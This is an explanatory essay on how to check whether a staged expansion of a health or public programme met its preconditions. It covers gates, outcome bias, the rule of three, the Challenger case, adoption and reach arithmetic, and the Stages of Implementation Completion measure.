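# Checking whether a staged expansion met its preconditions

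## What does it mean to check the preconditions of a staged expansion?

A staged expansion widens a programme, or the use of a technology, in planned steps, each larger than the last. Health ministries introduce vaccines this way, charities spread parenting courses, and AI developers now give a new model to a few selected users before opening it to wider groups. Expansions are usually staged because something that worked in a few places may fail or do damage in many, and it is better to find that out early. Each step should therefore wait until certain conditions hold. Checking the preconditions means finding out, during the expansion or afterwards, whether those conditions held before each step was taken.

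The malaria vaccine RTS,S went through a staged expansion. In October 2015, two independent groups that advise the World Health Organization (WHO) reviewed the vaccine's Phase 3 trial results and called for pilots in three to five settings in sub-Saharan Africa. WHO agreed in January 2016 because wide deployment needed further evaluation first, according to its *The malaria vaccine implementation programme (MVIP)*. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi became the pilot countries in April 2017. The key criteria for choosing them included well-functioning malaria and immunization programmes and a high burden of malaria, according to WHO's *MVIP countries*. WHO recommended wider use on 6 October 2021.

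Smaller programmes also check preconditions, but less formally. In *Factors related to the implementation and scale-up of physical activity interventions*, an interview study from Ireland, one coordinator described bringing in sports clubs phase by phase. For the fourth phase, 208 clubs applied and the programme accepted 120 because it did not have the staff to work closely with more.

Health programmes sometimes grow opportunistically, without a plan, because funding rises or donors change their priorities, as Adamou, Curran and colleagues (2013) observe in *Guide for Monitoring Scale-up of Health Practices and Interventions*. An unplanned expansion still needs nurses and drugs, but nobody wrote those needs down as conditions, so a later evaluator has to reconstruct them.

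### Gates

A gate is the decision point between two stages, at which expansion may proceed, wait, shrink or stop. Product developers use the same word. Cooper's *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System* describes a series of stages, typically five, with a gate before each that serves as both a quality check and an investment decision. The firm Stage-Gate, which sells the method, allows four decisions at a gate: go, kill, hold or recycle. Shrinking is not among them, and a product that has not yet launched has little to shrink, but a health service that already treats patients in fifty places can shrink and sometimes should.

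Governments also use gates. In the UK, the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) examines public projects at key decision points. NISTA's *Gate 4 Review* covers the point before a service goes live. Reviewers confirm that testing is complete, that the organisation has the resources it needs, that all parties have agreed plans for training, and that tested fallback arrangements exist. They also weigh the risk of going ahead with unresolved issues, so a gate is not a simple pass or fail. The reviewers are independent and, under NISTA's *Review Team Briefing Note* (2026), they collect and evaluate evidence on whether the project is ready for the next stage. Their role is to give guidance to the official in charge.

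Stages can differ in kind as well as in size. *Pathways for scaling up public health interventions* divides the process into four stages by the type of evidence available: development of the programme, a pilot or controlled test, a real-world trial across several settings, and dissemination to a whole population. In a staged expansion, size defines the steps, though the evidence should grow with it.

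Suppose a health ministry runs a new drug treatment in 10 clinics and plans to expand to 50, then to 500. It has set three conditions for each step: trained staff, a reliable drug supply and a working system for reporting harm. The programme has two gates, one before each step. The second is much more serious because it allows 450 new clinics to join at once, most of which the original team will never have visited.

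### Preconditions

A precondition is something that must be true before a stage begins. DG ECHO, the European Commission's humanitarian aid department, asks its partner organisations to list theirs. Its *7.4 Results Context and Conditions* requires preconditions to hold before activities start and before anyone commits resources. DG ECHO limits the word to conditions outside the partner's direct control, which would exclude staff training in the clinic programme because the ministry does the training itself. For checking an expansion, it is more useful to include the conditions managers control, because those are the ones they can most easily declare complete too early.

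Preconditions serve different purposes. Training protects the benefit of the treatment, since patients gain less from it when staff do not know how to give it. The reporting system guards against harm by ensuring that when the drug injures someone in a remote clinic, a person with the power to halt the programme hears about it. Poor training tends to worsen results, and eventually somebody asks why, but the lack of a reporting system does not worsen them. It may even make them look better, since unrecorded injuries do not count against the programme. The purposes overlap somewhat, because good training also prevents dosing errors, but it is usually possible to say what a condition is mainly for.

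Both kinds appear in the malaria case. In the *Proposed framework for policy decision on RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine*, an expert working group considered what would justify broader use before the pilots had ended. On harm, the group wanted enough data to be reassured that the safety signals in the earlier trial were probably due to chance. On benefit, it wanted trends in severe malaria or in deaths that were consistent with a working vaccine. These preconditions are about evidence, whereas the clinic programme's are about people, supplies and systems. The group also said that it did not require high coverage, including coverage of the vaccine's fourth dose. Saying so is good practice, because a later critic could otherwise fault the expansion for missing a target that nobody had made a condition.

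A precondition must hold before a stage begins, whereas evaluators observe fidelity, the degree to which sites deliver the core parts of a programme as planned, during the stage. The Society for Prevention Research's *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* requires that, before a programme is ready for scaling up, its developers have shown that it is effective and have available written materials, training in the core components, technical assistance and tools for monitoring fidelity. These tools can be a precondition, but fidelity itself cannot, because the new sites have not delivered anything yet.

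In the clinic programme, one precondition is that the nurses at the new sites finish their course before the expansion goes ahead. Whether they follow the dosing schedule six months later is a matter of fidelity. A site can meet one standard without the other, since trained nurses sometimes depart from the schedule and experienced nurses who missed the course may follow it. The drug supply is harder to classify because it has to be there on opening day and every day after. It is still a precondition, though one that must continue to hold, because it concerns what the staff have to work with, while fidelity concerns what they do with it.

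### Two kinds of inquiry

Evaluators use an implementation check to find out whether anyone attempted an expansion, how far it went and whether its preconditions held, and an outcome evaluation to find out what the programme changed for people or systems.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, makes a similar distinction. Its *Program Evaluation* (2021) defines a process evaluation as one that assesses how far a programme's essential elements are in place and conform to legal requirements, programme design, professional standards or customer expectations. An outcome evaluation assesses how far the programme achieved its objectives, and how it did so. GAO uses a separate term, impact evaluation, for studies that estimate what would have happened without the programme. The broader definition of outcome evaluation above covers both, because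 the words "as a result of" already imply some comparison of this kind. An older GAO glossary explicitly includes unintended effects among outcomes. That inclusion is worth keeping because so much harm is unintended.

An implementation check is close to GAO's process evaluation but depends more on timing. A process evaluator who visits in December can report that the essential elements are in place. An implementation check must also establish whether they were in place on the day somebody decided to expand.

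Practitioners have reasons to keep the two inquiries separate. Under the approach in the Institute for Reproductive Health's *Theory and Practice* (2013), evaluators of a pilot focus on measuring the innovation's effect. Once scaling up begins, they examine whether sites are implementing it with fidelity, at an acceptable pace and with the coverage the planners wanted. Adamou and colleagues say their guide is not a tool for measuring outcomes. The Northern Ireland Department of Finance uses two reviews, and a project can pass either one and fail the other. The first tests readiness before the project goes live, and the second assesses whether the promised benefits have arrived 12 to 18 months after completion.

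### The four questions

The whole inquiry comes down to four questions, and the order matters because each answer limits what the next can mean.

Checking the preconditions includes checking whether anyone attempted the expansion. Adamou and colleagues say that health programmes need procedures for monitoring "whether scaling up is actually occurring", but rarely gather this information. If a ministry announces 500 clinics and pays for only 60, we can learn almost nothing about the treatment from flat national health statistics.

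Evaluators use three shares to measure how far an expansion went, and these can differ widely. Adoption is the share of intended organisations that agree to take up the programme, coverage is the share that deliver it, and reach is the share of the intended population that receives it. If 460 of 500 intended clinics sign up, 400 of them treat patients, and those 400 treat 120,000 of the 300,000 people who need the drug, then adoption is 92 percent, coverage 80 percent and reach 40 percent. All three figures are correct, but quoting only adoption would make the expansion look much more complete than it was.

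Checking the preconditions of a staged expansion means establishing whether they held when the programme passed the gate and whether they held afterwards, with separate evidence for each. NISTA describes its own reviews as a snapshot at a point in time, and warns reviewers against a tick-box approach in which the presence of documents stands in for actual progress. A training plan on file, for example, doesn't show that nurses have been trained. One interviewee in *Scaling Early Parenting Interventions*, a study of how parenting programmes spread, visits to check: "I make sure they have all the things that they say they have".

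Even a sound snapshot goes out of date. Staff leave, for example, and the parenting study stresses regular funding to train their replacements. DG ECHO requires partners to monitor, throughout a project, its assumptions, meaning the favourable outside circumstances their plans depend on. Isakovic Suni (2022), a monitoring specialist at the European Commission, explains that the chain from activities to results is valid only if these conditions hold. A snapshot can also miss an earlier failure. A clinic that opened in March with untrained nurses and trained them in June will look sound in December, although the decision to open it was premature. The premature opening may not matter to someone judging the managers' present performance, but it is the main finding for someone judging the gate.

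The outcome evaluation examines what followed the expansion, including whether patients got better, whether some were harmed, and how much of either was due to the programme. How to interpret the results depends on the answers to the earlier questions. If clinics never had a steady supply of the drug, their disappointing health figures are weak evidence about whether the drug works.

### What evaluations of scaling up measure

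*Methodological considerations for evaluating scale-up programmes in healthcare* (Van Grootven, Sibilio and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent account of how researchers think such evaluations should work. The team searched two research databases, screened 6,338 titles and abstracts, and compiled the methodological advice they found. They did not appraise the quality of the studies, and a single researcher did the first screening, so the paper is best read as a summary of what specialists recommend.

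They arrive at eight domains. Three are adoption, coverage and reach, the shares described above. The fourth is fidelity, and the fifth is adaptations, the changes that sites make to fit a programme to local conditions. Effectiveness is the effect on the intended outcomes, ideally compared with the effect in earlier studies. Cited evidence shows drops of up to 50 percent between the first studies and the scaled-up programme. Cost includes both the direct expense of delivery and the wider burden of expansion, such as new infrastructure and administration. Institutionalization means that the health system has made the programme part of its own policies, training and budgets and no longer depends on outside support. Evaluators are also advised to watch for negative effects, because adverse events and inequalities grow with a programme just as its benefits do.

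Van Grootven and colleagues treat readiness as a consideration that comes before scaling up, rather than as one of the eight domains. They group it with the strength of the evidence, the programme's theory of how it works, the local context and baseline performance. They recommend a scalability assessment, a study of whether a programme can grow without losing its benefits, to help planners decide whether and how to proceed. This is sensible advice, but it applies before a step is taken. None of the eight domains covers checking afterwards whether the conditions that justified a step held when the programme took it. Institutionalization comes closest, since its indicators include training programmes, monitoring mechanisms and dedicated budget lines. But it measures how far a system has absorbed a programme, which can happen years after the programme expanded without meeting its preconditions.

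Studies tend to measure less than the advice recommends. Van Grootven and colleagues cite a systematic review of programmes in primary care, where most of the studies measured patient outcomes and only a minority measured coverage or institutionalization. So for many healthcare expansions, an evaluator can look up how patients fared but not how many of the intended clinics delivered the programme.

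## Why is a good outcome not enough to show that an expansion was sound?

An expansion is sound if the preconditions for each step held when the programme took that step. A good outcome does not show that they held, because a step can go well even when a precondition is missing. For example, a ministry could open fifty clinics before it was ready to, and still no patient might come to harm.

Managers at a gate must decide before they know the outcome, using only the evidence available that day. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards, who called a decision a bet and wanted people to judge it by "the stakes and the odds". Meeting a precondition improves the odds but doesn't guarantee a good result. Untrained nurses get many doses right and trained nurses still make some errors, so a good result is evidence that the precondition held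 only to the extent that the result would have been less likely otherwise. If ten clinics did well by luck despite a weak training system, expanding to fifty more will extend that system to more patients and unfamiliar sites, without the luck.

|  | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions held | Proceed if the next stage meets its own preconditions. Rare harm remains possible. | Find out whether the conditions were too weak, the programme does not work, or the stage was unlucky. |
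| Preconditions did not hold | Find out what prevented harm. Do not skip the conditions again on the strength of this result. | Pause or shrink, and put the missing conditions in place before judging the programme itself. |

An outcome evaluation shows which column a stage belongs in, but only an implementation check can show which row. When results are poor, the row helps to distinguish theory failure, where the stage was delivered as intended, from implementation failure, where inadequate delivery caused the poor result. People seldom check the row when results are good. As Baron and Hershey observe, governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. An expansion that succeeded without meeting its preconditions is therefore the one most likely to go unexamined, and its managers may take the same risk again with ten times as many clinics.

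### What a clean stage rules out

Suppose the ten clinics in the ministry's first stage treat 300 patients and record no serious injury. The true injury rate could be zero or well above it, and a short calculation shows how far above.

Let *p* be the chance that the treatment injures any one patient. Each patient then escapes injury with probability 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, all *n* patients escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the injury rate, the less likely a clean record becomes, so we can look for the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

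(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If no harm occurs in *n* independent cases, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the harm rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 cases, but it is close even with 20, giving an upper limit of 15 percent when the exact figure is 14 percent.

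For the ministry's 300 patients, the limit is 1 percent. The expanded programme in the previous section's example treats 120,000 people, so an injury rate of 1 percent would mean 1,200 injured patients. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the ministry would need about 30,000 cases without an injury, a hundred times as many as in its first stage.

Surgeons have made this mistake with published results. Eypasch and colleagues collected reports of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder, none of which recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries ran from 4 in 1,000 procedures to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. They therefore considered it premature or even irresponsible to call keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix based on a single study.

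The calculation assumes that cases are independent, but patients in the same clinic often share a nurse, a refrigerator and a batch of the drug. If harm would mainly come from a fault that affects a whole clinic, the ministry has closer to ten cases than 300, and the exact upper limit is about 26 percent of clinics. The calculation also assumes that later sites resemble the early ones, but planners often choose early sites because those sites work well, as WHO did with its malaria vaccine pilots.

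The upper limit is not an estimate of the likely rate, and treating it as one can distort later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism builds up when people combine probabilities. If none of 300 patients suffers any of three different injuries, the upper limit for each injury is 1 percent, and adding the three limits suggests a total risk of up to 3 percent. But the limit for suffering any of the three is still 1 percent, because none of the 300 patients did. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything already known about a risk, such as results from similar drugs, and considering the full range of uncertainty. An evaluator who has good evidence like this should use it. The rule of three is most useful for answering the claim that a clean record is enough evidence on its own.

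### What a clean stage says about a precondition

A clean stage is even weaker evidence about whether a particular precondition held. Suppose an official is 70 percent confident that all the nurses finished their training before the clinics opened. Suppose the chance of serious harm in a stage is 2 percent if they did and 10 percent if they did not.

Imagine 1,000 such stages. The nurses had finished their training in 700 of them, and 686 of those are clean. They had not finished in the other 300, and 270 of those are clean too. So of 956 clean stages, 686 had trained nurses:

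(0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.686 / 0.956 ≈ 72 percent

A stage without harm should make the official barely more confident than before. Using untrained nurses made harm five times as likely, but the chance of a stage without harm was still 90 percent, so that result was likely whether or not the nurses were trained.

Repeated clean stages raise confidence slowly. If the state of training stayed the same and the stages were independent, the official would need 25 clean stages in a row to reach 95 percent confidence. A harmful stage would be much more informative, lowering confidence from 70 percent to about 32 percent, but it would mean that patients had been hurt.

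Inspecting the training directly is easier. An inspector might pass 95 percent of sites where the training is complete and wrongly pass 10 percent of those where it is not. One pass would then raise the official's confidence that the training is complete from 70 percent to about 96. These rates are invented, and real checks can be worse, but even a fairly unreliable check of the training is better evidence of its completion than a clean stage.

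A good outcome is stronger evidence that a precondition was met when its absence would almost certainly have caused harm. If untrained nurses led to harm in 80 percent of stages, one stage without harm would raise the official's confidence that the nurses were trained to 92 percent. If a hospital operates normally all day, its staff can reasonably conclude that it had electricity. Most safeguards against rare accidents go untested for long periods, so good outcomes are weaker evidence that they were in place.

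### Outcome bias

People tend to give outcomes more weight than this arithmetic justifies. Baron and Hershey tested this tendency, known as outcome bias, by giving people descriptions of decisions that differed only in their outcomes.

In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. On average, the students rated the same decision 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 points higher. The design probably understated the effect, because each student rated both versions of a case and many remembered their earlier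 answer and repeated it.

Readers of a medical case might suspect that the physician knew more than they did, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment using simple gambles, where all 40 participants knew the odds. In one gamble, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, participants rated his decision 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

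In the last experiment, a worse decision could have a better outcome. Students in a class on decision making imagined another student choosing decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with a red card winning $20. In one version, the other student drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck held few red ones, but not after a red card. Switching after a loss was therefore a better decision than switching after a win. Yet when the other student won both times, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let that student decide for them again, and one became less willing. When the other student lost both times, 3 of the 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

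The original medical experiment had only 20 participants, so it could not measure the effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 online participants, each of whom saw a single version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The gap also appeared among the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count, although that is a small group. Most of the others thought that outcomes should count, so for many people the gap may reflect a considered view as well as a mistake. The study used only one scenario. It also had no version without an outcome, so it cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

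These participants were not professional evaluators, and they judged the quality of decisions rather than whether preconditions held. A manager who trusts a training record that contains an honest mistake may decide sensibly and still open a clinic that isn't ready. But the bias could easily affect an implementation check, since records are often ambiguous and someone who knows a stage went well may read them generously. Baron and Hershey found that understanding the problem does not remove it. Where possible, evaluators should record their findings on the preconditions before they see the results.

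### The Challenger launches

The space shuttle Challenger exploded on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The cause was a failed joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with the second as a backup for the first.

According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), neither NASA nor the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had burned into one. As more damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they accepted. In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center formally recognised that the two rings did not provide a fully reliable backup. George Hardy, who managed Marshall's booster project in 1979, testified that a backup had been a design requirement. In effect, NASA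 kept flying the shuttle after five safe flights even though it knew that a precondition did not hold.

The shuttle program completed 24 launches without a failure before Challenger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains in *System Effects* how these successes made O-ring damage seem acceptable. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, and engineers concluded they had fixed the problem. Sometimes the damage was so unusual that they did not expect it to recur. Eventually damage became so frequent that they took it as a sign the machine was behaving as predicted. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the O-rings were not a threat, and each decision to fly became a precedent for the next. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. NASA's formal pre-launch review did not stop it, because senior reviewers depended on the project teams' own analysis.

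In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman reports that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. The flight record could not support the managers' confidence. After 24 flights without a loss, the exact 95 percent upper limit on the risk per flight is about 12 percent, or roughly 1 in 8. By the rule of three, establishing the managers' figure from loss-free flights alone would take about 300,000 of them.

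Feynman also objected to counting the earlier flights as clean. After gas burned a third of the way through one ring's radius, officials claimed a safety factor of three, because the ring would fail only if the burn were three times as deep. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The crack shows that the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. An evaluator who recorded only whether each shuttle returned safely would have missed the ring damage, which was the most useful evidence from those flights.

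Feynman compared relying on earlier successes to playing Russian roulette. Vaughan rejects the comparison. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that engineering analysis and successful missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly. They can both be right, since Feynman was describing how weak the evidence was and Vaughan how sincerely people believed it was safe. Sincere belief makes the problem harder to catch, because nobody involved thinks there is anything to report.

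Vaughan also warns against hindsight. Almost every mission had anomalies on many parts, so the O-ring damage stood out much less before the accident than after it. This is a good reason not to treat the explosion as proof that everyone should have seen it coming. But it did not take hindsight to know that the backup was missing, because Marshall had recorded this three years before the accident.

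NASA made many changes after Challenger, but the same pattern returned. Another run of safe flights revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle and helped to justify cuts in safety staff. In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after it was struck by foam debris, which was also a familiar problem. The investigators listed "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the causes.

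### When do outcomes settle the matter?

Some people will object that only outcomes matter, since patients want to get better and have no interest in training records. They are partly right, because preconditions are valuable mainly for the results they protect. Baron and Hershey also accept that outcomes can be useful evidence. When an evaluator cannot learn what the managers knew, a bad result is a reasonable hint that they decided badly. Over a series of similar decisions, each result also helps to estimate the odds for the next. If a drug makes one patient in ten vomit within an hour, that will be obvious after the first 300 patients, and doctors can stop prescribing it.

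This works because the harm is common, quick and reversible. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in 1 patient in 10,000, a stage of 300 patients has about a 97 percent chance of showing no deaths, but expanding to 120,000 people would kill about 12. If a drug damages the liver after three years, a six-month stage provides no evidence of that damage, however many patients it includes. When harm is irreversible, the outcome may eventually reveal it, but too late for the people injured. Someone who cares only about outcomes therefore has good reason to check preconditions, since in these cases they are often the only evidence available before the damage is done.

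A harder objection to answer is that the programme may never have needed the precondition it missed. Planners sometimes copy conditions from another programme or add them out of caution, and nobody tests whether they make a difference. If the ministry required a five-day course and nurses who took only two days of it gave the drug just as safely, the other three days may have been unnecessary. If nobody has shown that a condition affects the outcome, an evaluator should report that it was unmet but not call the expansion dangerous.

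But one good result does not show that a condition was unnecessary. Suppose the official sees a 50 percent chance that the training matters, with the risks given earlier, and a 50 percent chance that it makes no difference, with a risk of 2 percent either way. A clean stage with untrained nurses should raise the official's belief that the training was unnecessary to only 52 percent. Comparing many similar clinics with and without the full course would give much better evidence. If the comparison shows no difference, the ministry should drop the requirement before the next gate and give its reasons.

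NASA could not have used this defence for the O-rings, because it had already classified the joint they sealed as one whose failure could cause the loss of the vehicle or its crew.

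## Was the expansion attempted, and how far did it go?

Researchers can end up evaluating a programme that never took place. If a ministry announces a treatment for 500 clinics but never releases the money, a researcher who compares deaths in those districts with deaths elsewhere will probably find no difference and may conclude that the treatment does not work at scale. The programme was a non-event, meaning that people planned or announced it but nobody carried it out. A non-event can also look like a success if deaths fall because of a mild winter and the ministry credits the programme.

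Most expansions happen to some extent, so the size of the error depends on reach. If the treatment does nothing for people who do not receive it, then

average effect on the intended population = reach × average effect on the people served

Suppose the treatment cuts the risk of death from 10 percent to 5. If everyone receives it, the death rate falls by five percentage points. If 18 percent receive it, the rate falls by 0.9 points, to 9.1 percent, which a researcher could easily miss. If no one receives it, the rate stays at 10 percent, however effective the treatment is.

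### Four states

An announced expansion can end up in four states.

An expansion has not been attempted if nobody has hired staff, approached sites or spent money on the new stage. Press releases and strategy documents are poor evidence of an attempt because they are so easy to produce.

An expansion is attempted and stalled if people do real work on it but the programme stops well short of its planned size. For example, the ministry might train nurses for 500 clinics and then run out of money for the drug.

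If sites are listed as participants but do not deliver the core parts of the programme, it has expanded in name only. This is the hardest state to detect from an office, because the paperwork may be complete.

It is expanded as planned if the intended number of sites deliver the core parts to the intended share of people.

If the ministry checks the preconditions, finds that its nurses are untrained and decides to wait, the check has worked. An expansion that nobody attempted is therefore not necessarily a failure. An evaluator should look for a decision to wait, because without one the plan may have been forgotten.

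The decision to expand can be hard to find. Jenniskens, Rasing and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of real-world scale-up processes for school-based mental health interventions*, interviewed 12 researchers about what had happened to their programmes after the trials ended. Most could not point to a clear moment of decision, and described offering the programme in more and more places. Evaluators of an expansion like this need their own rule for when the attempt began, such as the date of the first spending specific to the new stage.

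### From intended sites to people served

Sites within one expansion can be in different states, so it helps to count how many are in each. Adoption is the number of organisations that agree divided by the number intended, and coverage is the number that deliver divided by that same number. Reach is the number of people served divided by the number of people intended.

Suppose the ministry plans to expand to 500 clinics, each with 600 eligible patients. Of these, 400 agree to take part, 250 start, and 150 deliver the treatment to standard, meaning their fidelity scores pass a threshold set in advance. Those 150 clinics treat 60 percent of their eligible patients.

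Adoption is 400/500, or 80 percent. Coverage is 150/500, or 30 percent, if only clinics that meet the standard count as delivering. Because the clinics are the same size, reach is coverage multiplied by the share of patients treated at each clinic:

0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18

The programme properly serves 54,000 of the 300,000 people it was meant for, or 18 percent. No single step looks disastrous. Eighty percent of clinics agreed, 62.5 percent of those started, 60 percent of those met the standard, and the clinics that met it treated 60 percent of their patients. But the losses multiply:

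0.80 × 0.625 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.18

Improving the clinics that have already started would raise reach more than recruiting new ones. If every clinic agreed and the later shares stayed the same, reach would rise to 22.5 percent. If every clinic that has already started met the standard, it would rise to 30 percent. However, managers often find it easier to recruit more clinics, and doing so improves their adoption figure.

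If the other 100 clinics that started also treat 60 percent of their patients, another 36,000 people receive the drug from clinics that fall short of the standard. An evaluator estimating the benefit might leave these patients out, but one looking for harm must include them, since they may be at greater risk. In total, 90,000 people are exposed to the treatment, or 30 percent of the intended population.

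Real sites also differ in size. If the 150 clinics that meet the standard are large and serve half of all eligible patients, reach is 30 percent instead of 18, although coverage has not changed. If they are small rural clinics, reach could be far lower. When sizes vary, evaluators should add up the people reached rather than multiply shares of clinics.

### How a changed denominator hides a shortfall

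The ministry can make the same 150 clinics look much better by dividing by a smaller number.

| Clinics delivering to standard, as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics intended | 150/500 | 30% |
| Clinics that agreed | 150/400 | 37.5% |
| Clinics that started | 150/250 | 60% |

All three figures are accurate, and each measures something worth knowing. The last one is useful to a manager deciding which clinics need help, but it is misleading when a minister quotes it as the expansion's success rate, because it leaves out the 250 clinics that never started.

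A ministry can also quietly lower its target, for example from 500 clinics to 250, and then announce that every intended clinic has started. Some revisions are justified, such as when a clinic has closed or has no eligible patients. The evaluator should keep the number approved at the gate as the main denominator and report any later target beside it, with the date and reason for the change.

Denominators can also shrink because people do not reply to a survey. Jenniskens and colleagues identified 181 school programmes for preventing anxiety, depression or suicide, and the researchers behind 45 of them completed the survey. Of these, 25 reported an intention or efforts to scale up, which is 56 percent of those who replied but 14 percent of all the programmes. If everyone who did not reply had also intended or tried to scale up, the share would be 89 percent, so we cannot tell from the survey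 alone how common such attempts are. Only 10 of the 25 programmes were known to have reached more than ten schools.

Published cases have a similar problem. Nguyen, McLaren and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a framework to inform scale-up success for population health interventions*, examined 20 documented expansions and judged 16 of them successful. They included only cases with an explicit attempt and substantial evidence of the process, which suited their aim of learning how successful expansion works. The 80 percent success rate therefore doesn't apply to announced expansions in general, because those that were never attempted leave little to write about.

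### Dating each step

The Stages of Implementation Completion (SIC) records the date of each step a site takes, so it can show when sites gave up, which a count of open clinics cannot. *Observational measure of implementation progress in community based settings* (Chamberlain, Brown and Saldana, 2011) describes how the SIC was developed during a randomised trial of two ways to help 51 US counties introduce a foster care programme.

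The general version covers 46 activities in eight stages, according to *The relative value of Pre-Implementation stages for successful implementation of evidence-informed programs* (Alley, Chapman and colleagues, 2023). Three stages come before a site hires and trains staff. In Engagement, the site shows interest and receives information about costs. In Consideration of Feasibility, it finds out whether the programme is practical and identifies someone to champion it. In Readiness Planning, it prepares in detail, for example by meeting community partners. Later stages cover staffing, fidelity monitoring, the first clients and continuing delivery. A site reaches the last stage, competency, when it can show that it delivers the programme consistently and as intended.

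The organisation that supplies the programme enters the date on which a site satisfactorily completes each activity. Partly finished activities do not count. *Advancing the pragmatic measurement of sustainment* lists the measure's three scores as the time spent in each stage, the proportion of that stage's activities completed, and the number of stages completed. A clinic that spends 80 days on Readiness Planning and completes six of that stage's nine activities scores 80 days for duration and 67 percent for proportion.

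Dates also show when steps were taken in the wrong order. Every month, the SIC team checks the records for likely errors and asks the supplier about them. One example is a site that apparently served clients before it hired staff. Someone checking preconditions should be slower to assume a typing error, because the site may really have opened too early.

Alley and colleagues analysed records from 1,287 sites attempting 27 programmes, leaving out attempts still under way. Of these, 769 got past Engagement, 620 got past Consideration of Feasibility, 489 completed the preparatory stages and 455 served a client. The other 65 percent never served a client, and most of them gave up while still learning about the programme.

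It is debatable whether a site that only asked about costs attempted the expansion. If every site counts, 35 percent of attempts led to a start, compared with 59 percent if an attempt begins after Engagement. The average of the 27 programmes' start-up rates is higher, at 62 percent, because some programmes with many sites had low rates. An evaluator who reports any of these numbers should say which it is.

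Early progress strongly predicts whether a site will start. *Rates of sustainment in the Universal Stages of Implementation Completion* reports that in the original foster care trial, sites' progress through the first three stages predicted whether they would serve a client. In the larger dataset, Alley and colleagues estimated that a site completing 75 percent of the preparatory activities had a 95 percent chance of starting, compared with 2 percent for a site completing 25 percent. Progress in Readiness Planning was especially predictive. A site completing half of the activities in that stage had a 72 percent chance of starting, compared with 5 percent for a site completing half of the Engagement activities.

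Some of this relationship is built into the measure. A site that gives up in its first month cannot complete later activities, so it will have a low score and no clients whether or not the activities help. Committed sites may also be more likely both to prepare and to open. The results therefore do not show that making a reluctant site complete more activities would get it to start. One of the paper's authors, Lisa Saldana, has a conflict of interest because she led the development of the SIC and holds a licence for it, but she took no part in handling or analysing the data.

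The SIC is more convincing as a record of where attempts end. Among sites that completed the preparatory stages, 93 percent went on to serve a client but only 53 percent reached competency. A ministry that counted only openings would miss that gap. A spreadsheet with one row per clinic and a date for each step would reveal it without the full SIC.

### What US cities did with measures they had tested

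A government might not expand even a small, cheap measure that it has tested itself. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. The trials tested small changes to letters, emails and other messages. One trial sent some people with unpaid traffic fines a simplified letter and sent others the usual one.

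These measures should have been easy to keep because they cost little, city staff had helped design them, and any legal or political obstacles had usually been cleared before the trial. Starting in March 2021, the researchers contacted every department involved, asked whether it had used the tested message since the trial, and requested the current version. This took a year and an average of four exchanges per department, but they got an answer for all 73 trials.

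Cities had reused a tested message after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 percent. DellaVigna and colleagues call this adoption, but it is closer to coverage as defined above, because the department had to send the message, not just agree to it. The definition was also generous, since a city counted even if it had later stopped. After the other 53 trials, cities had not reused a message, so there was no continued use whose lasting effects on bill payments or job applications could be evaluated.

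Some of those measures had not worked and deserved to be dropped, but cities were not much more likely to keep the measures that had worked. In their policy brief, DellaVigna and colleagues report that cities kept 10 of the 33 measures with a positive and statistically significant effect, and 10 of the other 40. Effect size may have mattered more. Cities kept 38 percent of the measures in the top third by effect size and 17 percent in the bottom third. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only about 24 trials in each third, a real influence could easily have gone undetected.

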